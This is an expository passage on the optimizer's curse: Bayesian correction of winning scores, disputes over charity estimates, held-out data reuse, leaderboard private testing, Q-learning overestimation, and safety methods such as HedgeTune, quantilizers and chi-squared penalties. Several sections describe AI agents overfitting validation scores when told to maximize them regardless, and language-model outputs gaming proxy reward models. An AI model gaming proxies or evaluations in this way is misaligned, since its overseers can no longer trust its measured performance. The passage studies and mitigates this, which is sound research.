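If the prior is fully specified and the options are independent, the correction for a given score does not depend on the number of options, even though the bias in the winner's raw score grows with that number. A score of 3 has the same posterior mean whether it is the only score or the highest of a hundred. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed this out in 1994, and the result is known as Dawid's selection paradox because non-Bayesian methods generally do adjust for selection.

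*A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) illustrates the result with simulated drug tests. The true effects have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 4, so s is 0.2. In 500 runs Senn picked one of ten drugs at random, and in another 500 he picked the drug with the highest score. He then fitted a line in each group to predict the true effect from the score, and the slopes were 0.19 and 0.20. The selected drugs had higher scores, but their average true effect was the same as that of randomly picked drugs with the same score.

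The correction grows with the number of options, but only because the winning score tends to be higher. With these variances, a winning score of 3 falls by 2.4 and a winning score of 6 falls by 4.8.

It is still odd that the other scores make no difference. Senn traces this to the prior. Someone with a fully specified prior already knows the distribution of true values, so the other scores add nothing to that knowledge. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, points out that this is a strong assumption. To establish a normal prior from data, a researcher would need to know the true effects of dozens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of drugs.

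Senn's solution is a hierarchical prior. Suppose the drugs tested together are chemically similar and belong to a class with an unknown average effect. The other drugs' scores are then evidence about the class, and therefore about the winner. In his example, the winner scores 3, the other drugs' scores average 1, and the noise variance is 0.5. The true effects have a prior mean of 0 and a total variance of 1. The table applies his formula to different assumptions about how much of that total variance comes from differences between drugs in the same class.

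| Variance within the class | Winner's posterior mean, 1 drug tested | 5 drugs | 100 drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.08 | 2.19 |

If the drugs in a class are all equally good, a score of 3 among scores that average 1 must be mostly noise. If they differ a lot, the winner's lead is more believable, and the other scores are also evidence that the whole class is better than the prior mean of 0. In this example, the two effects cancel when the variance is split evenly.

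Even in the hierarchical model, selecting the drug for its high score makes no difference once the analysis includes the other scores. Anyone who reports a winner should therefore also report the losing scores, so that readers can use them to learn about the prior.

Senn finds it a little disturbing that the answer depends so heavily on how the variance is divided. Tests on a single class cannot show how much classes differ, so this has to come from prior knowledge. In *Dawid’s Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013), he writes that a hierarchical model only partly restores the non-Bayesian intuition, and he does not claim that either approach is right.

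### Choosing without a prior

A chooser who knows how noisy each score is but has no prior might simply take the option with the highest score. Another simple rule is to subtract a constant c times the standard deviation of each option's noise from its score, then take the option with the highest result. This second rule is a form of pessimism, which developers also use with language models.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that both rules can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best possible rule. In their model, the options' true values are nonnegative and drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The noise is normal, with a known standard deviation for each option.

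The highest-score rule can fail badly when a few options have enormous noise and the rest have none. One of the noisy options almost always wins, and its true value is little better than that of a random pick. Choosing the highest-scoring noiseless option would give nearly the best true value available. If most options are worth almost nothing and a few are worth a great deal, the ratio between these two true values has no upper limit.

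Subtracting c times each option's noise level from its score does not solve the problem. If c is small, the very noisy options still win. If c is large, the penalty rules out moderately noisy options, which include most of the good ones. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues give an example with both difficulties, where every value of c fails, even if the chooser sets c after seeing the scores. When the true values follow an exponential distribution, the ratio of the best rule's result to this rule's result grows in proportion to ln n.

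They propose a random cut-off instead. The chooser draws a random fraction between 0 and 1, keeps that fraction of the options, starting with the least noisy, and picks the one with the highest score. The cut-off is random because how much noise is too much depends on the spread of the true values, which the chooser does not know. The chooser needs to know only the order of the noise levels, not their sizes. If half of the options have small enough noise, the rule achieves at least 1/80 of the expected value of the best option. This guarantee is weak, but it holds however many options there are. When too few options have small noise, even a chooser who knows the distribution of true values may be unable to guarantee any fixed fraction of that value.

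Mahdian, Mao and Wang (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations*, make no assumption about the true values. They judge a rule by its largest expected regret over all possible true values. Picking the option with the highest score can again be arbitrarily worse than the best rule, even with two options and unbiased noise. They propose subtracting from each score an offset that depends only on the distribution of that option's noise. The offset balances the worst expected loss from rejecting a good option against that from accepting a bad one. The rule's worst-case regret is always within a constant factor of the lowest possible, although the factor they prove is 24 for two options and 57,000 in general.

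Mahdian and colleagues also find that taking the highest score is within a constant factor of the best rule whenever the noise is symmetric, however much its size varies between options. This is consistent with the result of Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, even though normal noise is symmetric, because the two papers make different assumptions about the true values. Mahdian and colleagues let the true values be anything, so a very noisy option might be far better than all the others. Every rule then risks a large regret, and the highest-score rule is not much worse than the rest. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues assume that the true values all come from the same distribution, in which case a chooser loses little by ignoring a few very noisy options. Knowing that the true values share a distribution therefore helps even a chooser who cannot specify it as a prior.

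### The dispute over charity estimates

People who compare charities or policies often have to choose between a modest estimate with good evidence and a huge estimate with very little. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, argued against taking the huge estimates at face value. He objected to ranking options by a rough calculation of expected value without considering how reliable that calculation is.

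One of his examples is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same formula gives the new restaurant about 3.97 and the older one about 4.70.

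Karnofsky writes that BeerAdvocate gives no formal justification for adding 10 reviews instead of 1 or 100, and that it is unclear what one would look like. The normal model does provide a justification, because it implies that the right number of imaginary reviews is the variance among reviews of the same beer divided by the variance among the beers' true ratings. A site with millions of reviews could estimate both variances. His point is stronger for charities, where the right comparison group is debatable. A deworming charity's prior could be the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and nobody has measured any of these averages.

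He also applies the normal model to extravagant claims, such as a stranger's threat to cause enormous harm unless someone hands over $10. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error in a claimed value X has standard deviation X. The posterior mean is then X/(X² + 1), which falls as X rises above 1. It is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for 10 and about 0.01 for 100.

This result depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. If the standard deviation of the error stayed at 10, the posterior mean would be X/101, and a claim a thousand times larger would make it a thousand times larger. The result also depends on the shape of the prior. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but said that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior is right for such threats. He added that the mistake is using unadjusted figures, not trying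 to maximize expected value.

Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the prior matters. He started from an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and supposed this was better than 95% of charities working on the disease. If the middle 95% of charities span a tenfold range of cost-effectiveness, the typical charity saves a life for about $260. If they span a 10,000-fold range, it saves one for about $4,500. Barry suggested this was the main underlying disagreement between Giving What We Can and GiveWell.

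Karnofsky concludes that explicit corrections are usually too difficult, so he prefers an intuitive prior that draws on many kinds of experience. Christian Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, objects to this in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepts that Smith and Winkler's remedy may work very well for an organization with many past estimates and measured results, but most charitable programs have no such record. He calls the general remedy a "wrong-way reduction", meaning a simple solution to a hard problem, but one that requires something people usually do not have.

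In his view, someone who cannot say whether an event has a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 does not have a usable prior, and calling a hunch a Bayesian adjustment gives it undeserved authority. Assigning equal probabilities to every possibility does not solve this. That works for someone who knows that a friend is one block away but not in which direction, but it could be dangerous for someone guessing whether tripling the dose of a vitamin will more than triple its benefit or less than triple it. That person would do better to consult an expert.

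Defenders of the Bayesian correction reply that disagreement about the prior doesn't make the method wrong, and that people can check whether their choice depends on the prior. In the earlier example with a prior mean of 0, B is the better choice for any prior variance below 3.5, so the chooser only needs good reason to think the variance is below that level. Ranking by raw scores doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a prior, because under the normal model it gives the same order as an extremely wide prior, which is rarely a sensible assumption.

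This reply works when all the plausible priors lead to the same choice. When they lead to different choices, as with Barry's figures, Christian Smith's objection still holds, and no formula can make up for the missing evidence. The Coverage Critic post recommends evaluating an opportunity with several models, favoring projects whose results people can measure soon, and learning more about the subject.

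Karnofsky likewise gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support, and the normal model shows why. Suppose that four independent estimates of option A average 3 and each has a noise variance of 4. Their average has a noise variance of 1, which raises A's posterior mean from 0.6 to 1.5 and puts it ahead of B's 1.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a noise variance of 2.5, A's posterior mean is only 0.86, and B is still the better choice. Several models that rely on the same study may therefore add little evidence. GiveWell's case for deworming charities, for example, depended on follow-ups to a single study.

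## Measuring the chosen option again on fresh data

Someone with no usable prior can still get an unbiased forecast by measuring the winner a second time. The error in the second score played no part in the selection, so it still averages zero. This holds for any way of choosing, and the chooser doesn't need to know how noisy the first scores were or how many options there were.

Rescoring doesn't remove fixed errors, so the second measurement has to be new in every respect in which the first could have been wrong. If a laboratory reruns the same blood samples, the new result still includes any error that came from testing an unusual group of patients. To remove that error, the laboratory has to recruit new patients.

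### What the second measurement costs

Suppose two options have true values of 0 and 1, and that using all the data gives each a score with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Choosing the higher score picks the worse option 24% of the time, so expected regret is 0.24, and the winning score is 0.44 too high on average. The chooser could instead use half the data to pick the winner and the other half to estimate its value. That estimate is right on average. But a score from half the data has noise of standard deviation 1.41, so the chooser picks the worse option 31% of the time, and the estimate is less precise.

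Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision. The chooser picks an option using the first half of the data and estimates its value on the second half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. This average estimates the value of an option chosen using only half the data. If the chooser then adopts the option that scores best on all the data, the forecast will be slightly too low on average. In this example, the forecast averages 0.69, while the adopted option's true value averages 0.76.

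Collecting new data for the winner alone avoids this trade-off, because all the original data can go into the choice. If there were ten options, measuring the winner again with the same precision costs a tenth as much as the first round. It is tempting to average the winner's two scores to reduce the noise, but this brings half of the bias back. (A posterior mean can safely use both scores.)

A second measurement corrects the forecast but does not find a better option. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, point out that no correction to the estimate of a policy's value will make an ineffective policy effective. The new score can still help with a later decision, such as whether to keep an existing product instead. But if new products must reach a minimum score to replace the existing one, that is another selection,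 and the second scores of the products that pass will be too high on average.

### Reusing the same held-out data

Suppose a team takes five equally good finalists into a second round and picks the one with the best second score. If the new errors have a standard deviation of 1, that score is 1.16 too high on average, as it would be if there had been no first round. For an unbiased forecast, the team would need to measure the chosen finalist a third time.

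The same thing can happen gradually when a developer tests one version of a system after another on the same held-out data and keeps whatever improves the score. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard result to limit the damage. Let V be a model's accuracy on new examples and U its accuracy on n held-out examples. Suppose that the whole process, whatever feedback it received, could only have produced one of M models. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between U and V is no larger than

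√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

for all M models at once. With 5,000 held-out examples and δ = 5%, the limit is 1.9 percentage points for a single model and 4.2 points for a million. The developer may test only a few dozen models, but M has to include every model that different feedback would have led to.

Giving less feedback therefore makes the limit tighter. Bertran and colleagues use a version of the "ladder", a method that tells the developer only whether a new model beat the best one so far. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible patterns of answers leading to the seventh improvement. That model's accuracy on 5,000 held-out examples is then within 4.7 points of its true accuracy. (This figure uses a stricter confidence level, so that the limits for all seven improvements hold together.)

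The researchers tested this with AI agents that developed models for eight datasets. Agents that received only these yes-or-no answers did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. In another test, a fresh agent received the training data and a summary of the winning approach in at most 32 or 64 tokens, but no held-out data. It largely reproduced the original performance, so the winning approach probably depended little on errors in the held-out data. This may explain why machine-learning benchmarks have often stayed informative after years of reuse.

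That protection depends on how the agents search. Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data. These gaps disappeared when a fresh agent rebuilt the models from short summaries.

### The best of 25 layers

Research on detecting depression from speech provides an unusually direct measurement of selection bias. A pretrained speech encoder is a neural network that turns a recording into features, layer by layer. Researchers often test every layer and report the best result. Pérez-Toro, Gimeno-Gómez and Rückert measured the effect of this habit in a 2026 preprint, *When Layer Selection Misleads Speech Depression Detection*, as Maier (2026), in *Best of 25 Is Not a Result*, reports. (Maier is a colleague of the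 first author.)

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen depressed speaker a higher score than a randomly chosen speaker without depression. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They used cross-validation, repeatedly training on most of the participants and testing on the rest. Researchers usually pick the layer with the best test results and report those same results. In nested selection, they pick the layer using only the training participants, then test it on the others.

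For five encoders with 25 layers each, the usual practice inflated AUC by 0.05 to 0.09, and by 0.07 on average. The table shows the encoder with the largest gap and three controls in which the features had no real relationship to the labels.

| Features and labels | Best of 25, same test data | Nested selection |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 encoder, real labels | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Real encoder features, shuffled labels | 0.59 | 0.50 |
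| Random features | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Italian recordings, shuffled labels | 0.58 | 0.50 |

With shuffled labels, the bias was 0.08 for 140 participants and 0.14 for 40. This fits the noise model well. If noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, a bias of 0.08 at 140 implies about 0.15 at 40. Random features probably produced a larger bias than real ones because layers of the same encoder resemble each other, so their errors are partly shared.

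The dataset also has an official test set, but it includes only 47 speakers. Whisper, one of the five encoders, had the lowest AUC in cross-validation, 0.54, but scored 0.77 on the test set, where the order of the encoders almost reversed. A small fresh sample can give an unbiased score for a chosen option and still be too noisy to rank the options.

### Private entries on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking users to choose the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. It identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

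They submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much noise alone could contribute. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score was uncertain by roughly 20 points either way, so the ranges overlapped and a difference of this size is unsurprising. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

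If those ranges are 95% intervals, the noise has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of two identical copies would then score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21. Singh and colleagues also simulated versions that differed in true quality, but the results are hard to use because the summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Either figure would also include real improvement as well as noise.

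A leaderboard could remove the bias that noise causes by discarding the private votes and scoring the released version using only new votes. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for a company with models on the leaderboard, instead recommend publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions. As with Senn's drug tests, the losing versions' scores would help readers judge how much of the winner's lead is noise.

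### Agents that choose their own best solution

AI agents that build machine-learning models face this problem many times in a single run. An agent may write dozens of candidate programs, score each on validation data, and submit the one with the best score. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found that validation scores predicted test performance with only 72.2% accuracy.

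*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past data-science competitions. In those experiments, choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This figure measures the agents' loss in performance on that test set, and it probably exaggerates the loss on new data, because the best test score is itself the highest of several noisy scores.

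Part of the problem was that candidates could use different random splits of the data, so a weak program could win with a lucky split. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent, AIRA2, uses the same split for every candidate, so most of the noise from the split is shared and cancels when candidates are compared. The system trains candidates on 80% of the labeled data, uses another 10% to guide the search, and reserves the last 10% for the final choice. It also hides the labels for both evaluation sets from the agent.

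With this design, average performance kept improving between 24 and 72 hours of search, from the 81.5th percentile among competitors to the 83.1st. The researchers conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorization of the validation data, caused the decline that others had called overfitting. If the system picks the highest of several scores on the final 10%, that score is still an optimistic forecast, so an unbiased forecast needs the separate test set.

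More consistent validation can also have a drawback. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), strict validation instructions slightly improved the solutions that agents selected but made the best solution in the pool worse. The paper suggests but does not test that the gap between the selected and best solutions grows with the variety of validation methods in the pool, not the number of submissions.

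### When no fresh data are available

One alternative is to estimate the winner's true value from its winning score, accounting for the fact that it won. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed this approach in *Inference on Winners* (2024), and Berman and colleagues compare it with other corrections. When the errors are independent and normal, the method takes the runner-up's score as given, so the winner's score must lie above it. It then finds the true value for which the observed score would be the median of the possible winning scores. The resulting estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

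For a winning score of 2 and noise of standard deviation 1, the corrected estimates are:

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 1.69 |
| 1.9 | −4.84 |

A clear win needs almost no correction. But if an option truly worth 2 beat another option's score of 1.9, it would usually do so by much more than 0.1, so the method treats a narrow win as evidence of a very low true value. That is hard to take literally. The method's confidence intervals can also become extremely wide near a tie. Andrews and his coauthors therefore propose a hybrid that rules out values outside a cautious interval wide enough to cover every possible winner. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found the hybrid more stable than resampling methods, but its intervals were wider than necessary.

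In their May 2026 paper, Berman and colleagues examine when any correction is worthwhile. In simulated tests of two product versions on 20 to 100 people, cross-fitting gave the least biased forecasts when the versions differed by at most half a standard deviation of individual outcomes. At 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected average was best. With 100 people, a difference that large is four times its standard error, so noise almost never makes the worse version win. They also warn that correcting the bias can make an estimate less precise, so a company might be unable to show that a new version beats its current one, even when it does.

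When the choice is a quantity rather than an item from a list, a formula can sometimes estimate the bias. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) derives such a formula for decisions that depend smoothly on the data. Each observation shifts the decision towards whatever would have worked best for that observation, and is then used to score the decision. The formula multiplies these two effects, averages the product over the observations, and divides that average by the number of observations.

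Suppose a bakery chooses how many loaves to bake, and its penalty is the square of the difference between that number and demand. Daily demand has a standard deviation of 10, and the bakery has records for 20 days.

1. The number with the lowest average penalty over those days is the average demand.
2. Its penalty on the same 20 days averages 95, slightly less than the variance of 100, because the bakery fitted the number to those days.
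3. On new days the penalty averages 105. This is the variance of 100, plus 5 for the error in the estimated average demand.

The score is therefore too favorable by 10, which matches the formula: 2 × 100/20 = 10. In general the formula is approximate, with an error that shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of observations.

The correction needs only one optimization, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation needs one for each observation. In a portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, the correction tracked the true performance closely enough to find the best setting. Five-fold cross-validation underestimated performance because each decision used less data. But the correction requires detailed knowledge of how the decision responds to the data, and it does not apply directly to a choice between separate options or to purely linear problems.

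### When a second sample repeats the error

The bakery's records show how any number of loaves would have performed, including numbers it never baked. For many decisions, the records show only how the chosen option turned out. A hospital, for example, knows how a patient did on the treatment they received, but not how they would have done on another. Analysts often use a model to predict the missing outcomes, choose a policy based on those predictions, and then use predictions again to estimate the policy's benefit.

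Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that evaluating with a second model trained on separate data can leave the bias unchanged, even though the evaluation seems independent. Their simplest example has one treatment with a dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises linearly from zero to a peak, then falls linearly back to zero at a dose of 1. Suppose the peak is a benefit of 10 at a dose of 0.9.

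1. An analyst has unlimited, noise-free data from patients who received random doses, spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. The analyst assumes that benefit is proportional to dose and fits a line through the origin by least squares. Its slope is the average of dose times benefit, divided by the average squared dose. These averages are 3.17 and 0.33, so the slope is 9.5.
3. The line rises all the way, so the model recommends a dose of 1 and predicts a benefit of 9.5.
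4. The true benefit at that dose is zero. The disappointment is 9.5, and the regret is 10.

A second sample gives exactly the same line and false prediction. Averaged over all doses, the model's error is only −0.25, but the chosen dose is where the model overestimates most. Ordinary accuracy checks may also miss the problem. If the peak is at 0.99, the line explains about 96% of the variation in benefit, yet it predicts a benefit of 9.95 at a dose where the true benefit is zero.

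The error is fixed, in the sense used earlier, because both models assume a straight line. Giving the recommended dose to new patients would reveal the error immediately. Held-out data help only if they include measurements of the chosen option's effect.

A flexible model may not solve the problem, because such models usually produce simple fits when data are scarce. Bastani and colleagues give an example with two cities. A refugee's true outcome is bx in both cities, where x is a personal characteristic that is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nearly all past refugees went to city B, so the data barely show whether x has the same effect in city A. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, assigns half of b to an effect of x in both cities and half to an extra effect in city B, so it predicts bx in city B but only bx/2 in city A.

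The model recommends city A to everyone with a negative x because it predicts an outcome half as bad there. The predicted average outcome is about 0.2b too high, since moving people doesn't change their outcomes. A second ridge regression tends to split the effect in the same way, so it appears to confirm the false gain. This error disappears with enough data if the share of people sent to city A stays the same, unlike the error from the straight line.

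Bastani and colleagues then simulated realistic refugee placement, with 43 locations and 33,000 past cases, in which no assignment of people to places could raise expected employment. A method from earlier research on refugee matching still estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. Retraining the models on resampled data reduced the false gains for some types of model but not for others.

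The alternative, inverse probability weighting, uses only the real outcomes of people who happened to receive what the new policy would have given them, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it. If the assignment probabilities are known and the policy was chosen on other data, the estimate is unbiased, but it can be very noisy because it may rely on few people. If all 43 locations took equal numbers at random, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have gone where a new policy would send them.

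The simulation shows that the evaluation method can produce estimated gains where none exist, but it does not show that the gains published for real refugees were false. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated refugee matching in the United States with inverse probability weighting and related methods. The estimated gains stayed similar in size and were statistically significant in most cases. These results support the policy much better than the original predictions did, although some of these researchers had proposed the policy.

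Other published gains may not have been checked this way. Bastani and colleagues identified 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two measured that improvement with model predictions, and 35 used the same model for both the optimization and the measurement.

### When the highest estimate feeds into later ones

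In reinforcement learning, an overestimate can spread from one decision to the next. Q-learning, a method from 1989, estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation, or state. After an action, it moves that action's estimate towards

reward + γ × (the highest estimate in the next state),

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. This highest estimate is subject to the optimizer's curse.

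Suppose a chain of states has three actions in each state. No action earns any reward, so every true value is zero. Let each estimate have an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. In the last state, the highest estimate averages 0.85. One state earlier, the estimates for all three actions include an average of 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.76, from the last state, and taking the highest adds another 0.85, giving 1.61. One state before that, the average is 2.29. In a long chain it approaches 8.5, ten times the average error from a single choice.

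Overestimates can change which action the algorithm chooses only if they are larger for some actions than for others. Suppose one action ends the task with a guaranteed reward of 0.6, while another leads to a state where every action is worth zero. If that state has two actions with noisy value estimates, the second route's estimated value is 0.51 on average, so the algorithm tends to take the 0.6. With three such actions, the average rises to 0.76, and the algorithm tends to choose the second route and forgo the reward.

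Double Q-learning keeps two sets of value estimates, A and B, and uses each new experience to update only one of them. To update A, it finds the action with the highest estimate in A but uses B's estimate of that action's value. If B's errors are independent of A's, they average zero for the chosen action. The second route's estimated value is then zero on average, whether it leads to two noisy actions or three.

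Choosing an action with one estimate and valuing it with another can cause the opposite error when the actions' true values differ. In the earlier example with true values of −1, 0 and +1, this gives 0.68 on average when the two estimates are equally noisy. That is the correct average value for the chosen action, but the target in Q-learning is the value of the best action, which is 1. Double Q-learning therefore tends to underestimate the target by the expected regret.

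Thrun and Schwartz showed in 1993 that if n actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −e and +e, the inherited overestimate is γe(n − 1)/(n + 1), or γe/3 for two actions and γe/2 for three. Van Hasselt introduced double Q-learning in 2010 and tested it on roulette, where a $1 bet loses about 5 cents on average and the player can also walk away. After 100,000 trials, ordinary Q-learning with one standard learning schedule still valued the bets at more than $20 each. With a separate table entry for every action, such errors eventually fade if the algorithm tries each action often enough and shrinks its learning steps at a suitable rate. Neural networks share parameters between states, so this guarantee doesn't hold and their errors can persist.

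Later methods adapted the idea to neural networks. Double DQN, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver introduced in 2015, chooses an action with the current network and estimates its value with an older copy. The copy's errors resemble the current network's, so some overestimation remains. For continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proposed training two networks and using the lower of their two values. Soft actor-critic, a widely used method for robot control, does the same. Using the lower value causes some underestimation, but it is meant to stop overestimates from spreading.

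Language-model training mostly uses other methods, such as PPO and GRPO, which learn from the rewards of sampled outputs and do not take a maximum over estimated action values. These methods avoid this feedback loop but are still subject to the optimizer's curse.

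## Changing how the option is chosen

Picking the highest posterior mean works best only if the chooser has the right distributions for the true values and the errors. *AISC team report*, a 2023 write-up from an AI safety research program, points out that a chooser with the wrong distributions maximizes an estimate of the posterior mean, which is itself a proxy with errors. The original problem then applies to that estimate, and adding beliefs about how reliable the beliefs are would only create another estimate with the same problem. Other methods need less knowledge because they change the selection rule instead of correcting the scores. Most of them limit how much a high score can raise an option's chance of selection.

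### Searching less

If the winner's true value rises and then falls as the search grows, the chooser can stop near the peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose HedgeTune, a procedure for finding that peak. To use it, the developer needs a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true values.

1. Convert each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1, and let g(u) be the average true value of outputs at that percentile.
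2. The highest of n random percentiles has the density n × u^(n−1). Averaging g(u) with this density gives the average V from best-of-n.
3. Find the n at which this average stops rising, and round it to a whole number.

Suppose, for example, that g(u) = u − u^100. True value then follows the score closely up to about the 95th percentile, drops to 0.62 at the 99th and reaches zero at the top. The average V from best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100), which peaks at n = 10. Best-of-10 gives 0.82, while best-of-100 gives 0.49, the same as a random pick.

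HedgeTune needs true values, but not a model of the noise. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once, with a judge that would be too expensive to run on every output. The sample has to include enough high-scoring outputs, because the result of best-of-1,000 depends mostly on the top few tenths of a percent of outputs. The best n also changes with the reward model. In Aouad and colleagues' model, for example, it can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons in the training data.

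Khalaf and colleagues also state an overly general theorem, that for any bounded true objective the average V either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. With the rare errors of 20 points described earlier, the average V rises, falls and rises again, and it would still do so if V had a very high cap. For best-of-n, the average V turns at most as many times as g(u) does. If g(u) turns more than once, a search for a single turning point may find the wrong one, so it is safer to plot the whole curve.

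A developer can also keep n fixed and select less strictly. Soft best-of-n draws n options and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(bU). At b = 0 every option is equally likely, and as b grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune can also set b. It finds the value at which higher-scoring options in the pool stop being better on average, when each option is weighted by its probability of being picked.

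Khalaf and colleagues propose a third rule, best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and uses the result as n in best-of-n. If scores are percentiles, its KL divergence is within about 0.007 of the minimum for the same average score. A developer can therefore imitate soft optimization at many levels of pressure without retraining the model.

They tested these rules on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, using small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one. Where best-of-n peaked and then declined, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen b reached the same peak without declining. When a proxy disagreed with the gold reward throughout, the best setting was b = 0, which ignores the proxy.

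### Quantilizers

When nobody can measure true values, a developer may still trust the distribution that options normally come from, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI presented in 2015, ranks actions by their proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of this base distribution.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If harm is never negative, expected harm therefore can't exceed 1/q times its base level, whatever the proxy's errors are. Suppose one action in 100,000 causes $1 million of damage and the rest cause none, so the base level is $10. If the harmful actions have the highest scores, a maximizer picks one and causes $1 million of damage. With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most $100, and with q = 0.01 it is at most $1,000.

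Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It can only choose an option it has drawn, so any option is at most n times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. But a quantilizer has the highest average score of any rule with the same limit. In the earlier example with normal true values and noise of equal variance, picking from the top 1% raises V by 1.9 on average, compared with 1.8 for best-of-100.

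With a quantilizer, searching a larger pool also doesn't increase the optimization pressure. In the example with rare errors of 20 points, one option in 2,000 has an error of +20, so about 5% of the options in the top 1% have that error. A random choice from the top 1% has an average V of about 2.5, which is close to the highest average that best-of-n can reach, and it doesn't fall as the pool grows. If q were 0.1% instead of 1%, half of the eligible options would have the error and the average V would be about 1.8. The fraction q therefore has to be well above the frequency of the worst errors, and the chooser may not know that frequency.

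The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If ordinary actions already carry a substantial risk of disaster, limiting the risk to 100 times that level offers little protection. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One difficulty is that the bound covers only a single choice. An agent that makes ten choices in a row with q = 0.1 could make a harmful sequence up to 10 billion times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans would keep the limit at 10, but it requires a trusted distribution over those plans.

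### KL and chi-squared penalties

A KL penalty also keeps a policy near a trusted distribution, but when scores are heavy-tailed it can allow a very large proxy gain with almost no improvement in V. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead. This divergence, χ², is the average of (w − 1)² over the old distribution, where w is an output's new probability divided by its old one.

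In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy that favored scores above one million had a far smaller KL divergence than one that favored scores above 1,000, but a far larger chi-squared divergence, about 100 million compared with 100,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true objective have a correlation r above zero in the base distribution. They prove that, with both gains in standard deviations,

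gain in V ≥ (gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

The result follows in three steps:

1. Measure U and V in standard deviations from their base averages. Then U = rV + √(1 − r²) × e, where e has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with V in the base distribution.
2. Under the new policy, the average of e is the base average of (w − 1) × e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √χ².
3. The gain in U is therefore at most r times the gain in V, plus √((1 − r²) × χ²). Rearranging gives the bound.

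The bound holds for any errors with finite variance, including systematic errors and errors that depend on V. Developers can use it by maximizing the average score minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a weaker correlation r gives a larger penalty.

The bound soon becomes uninformative because it allows for the worst errors consistent with the correlation. The table assumes normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.85, and a random choice from the top scores.

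| Options kept | χ² | Guaranteed gain in V | Gain if the noise is normal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
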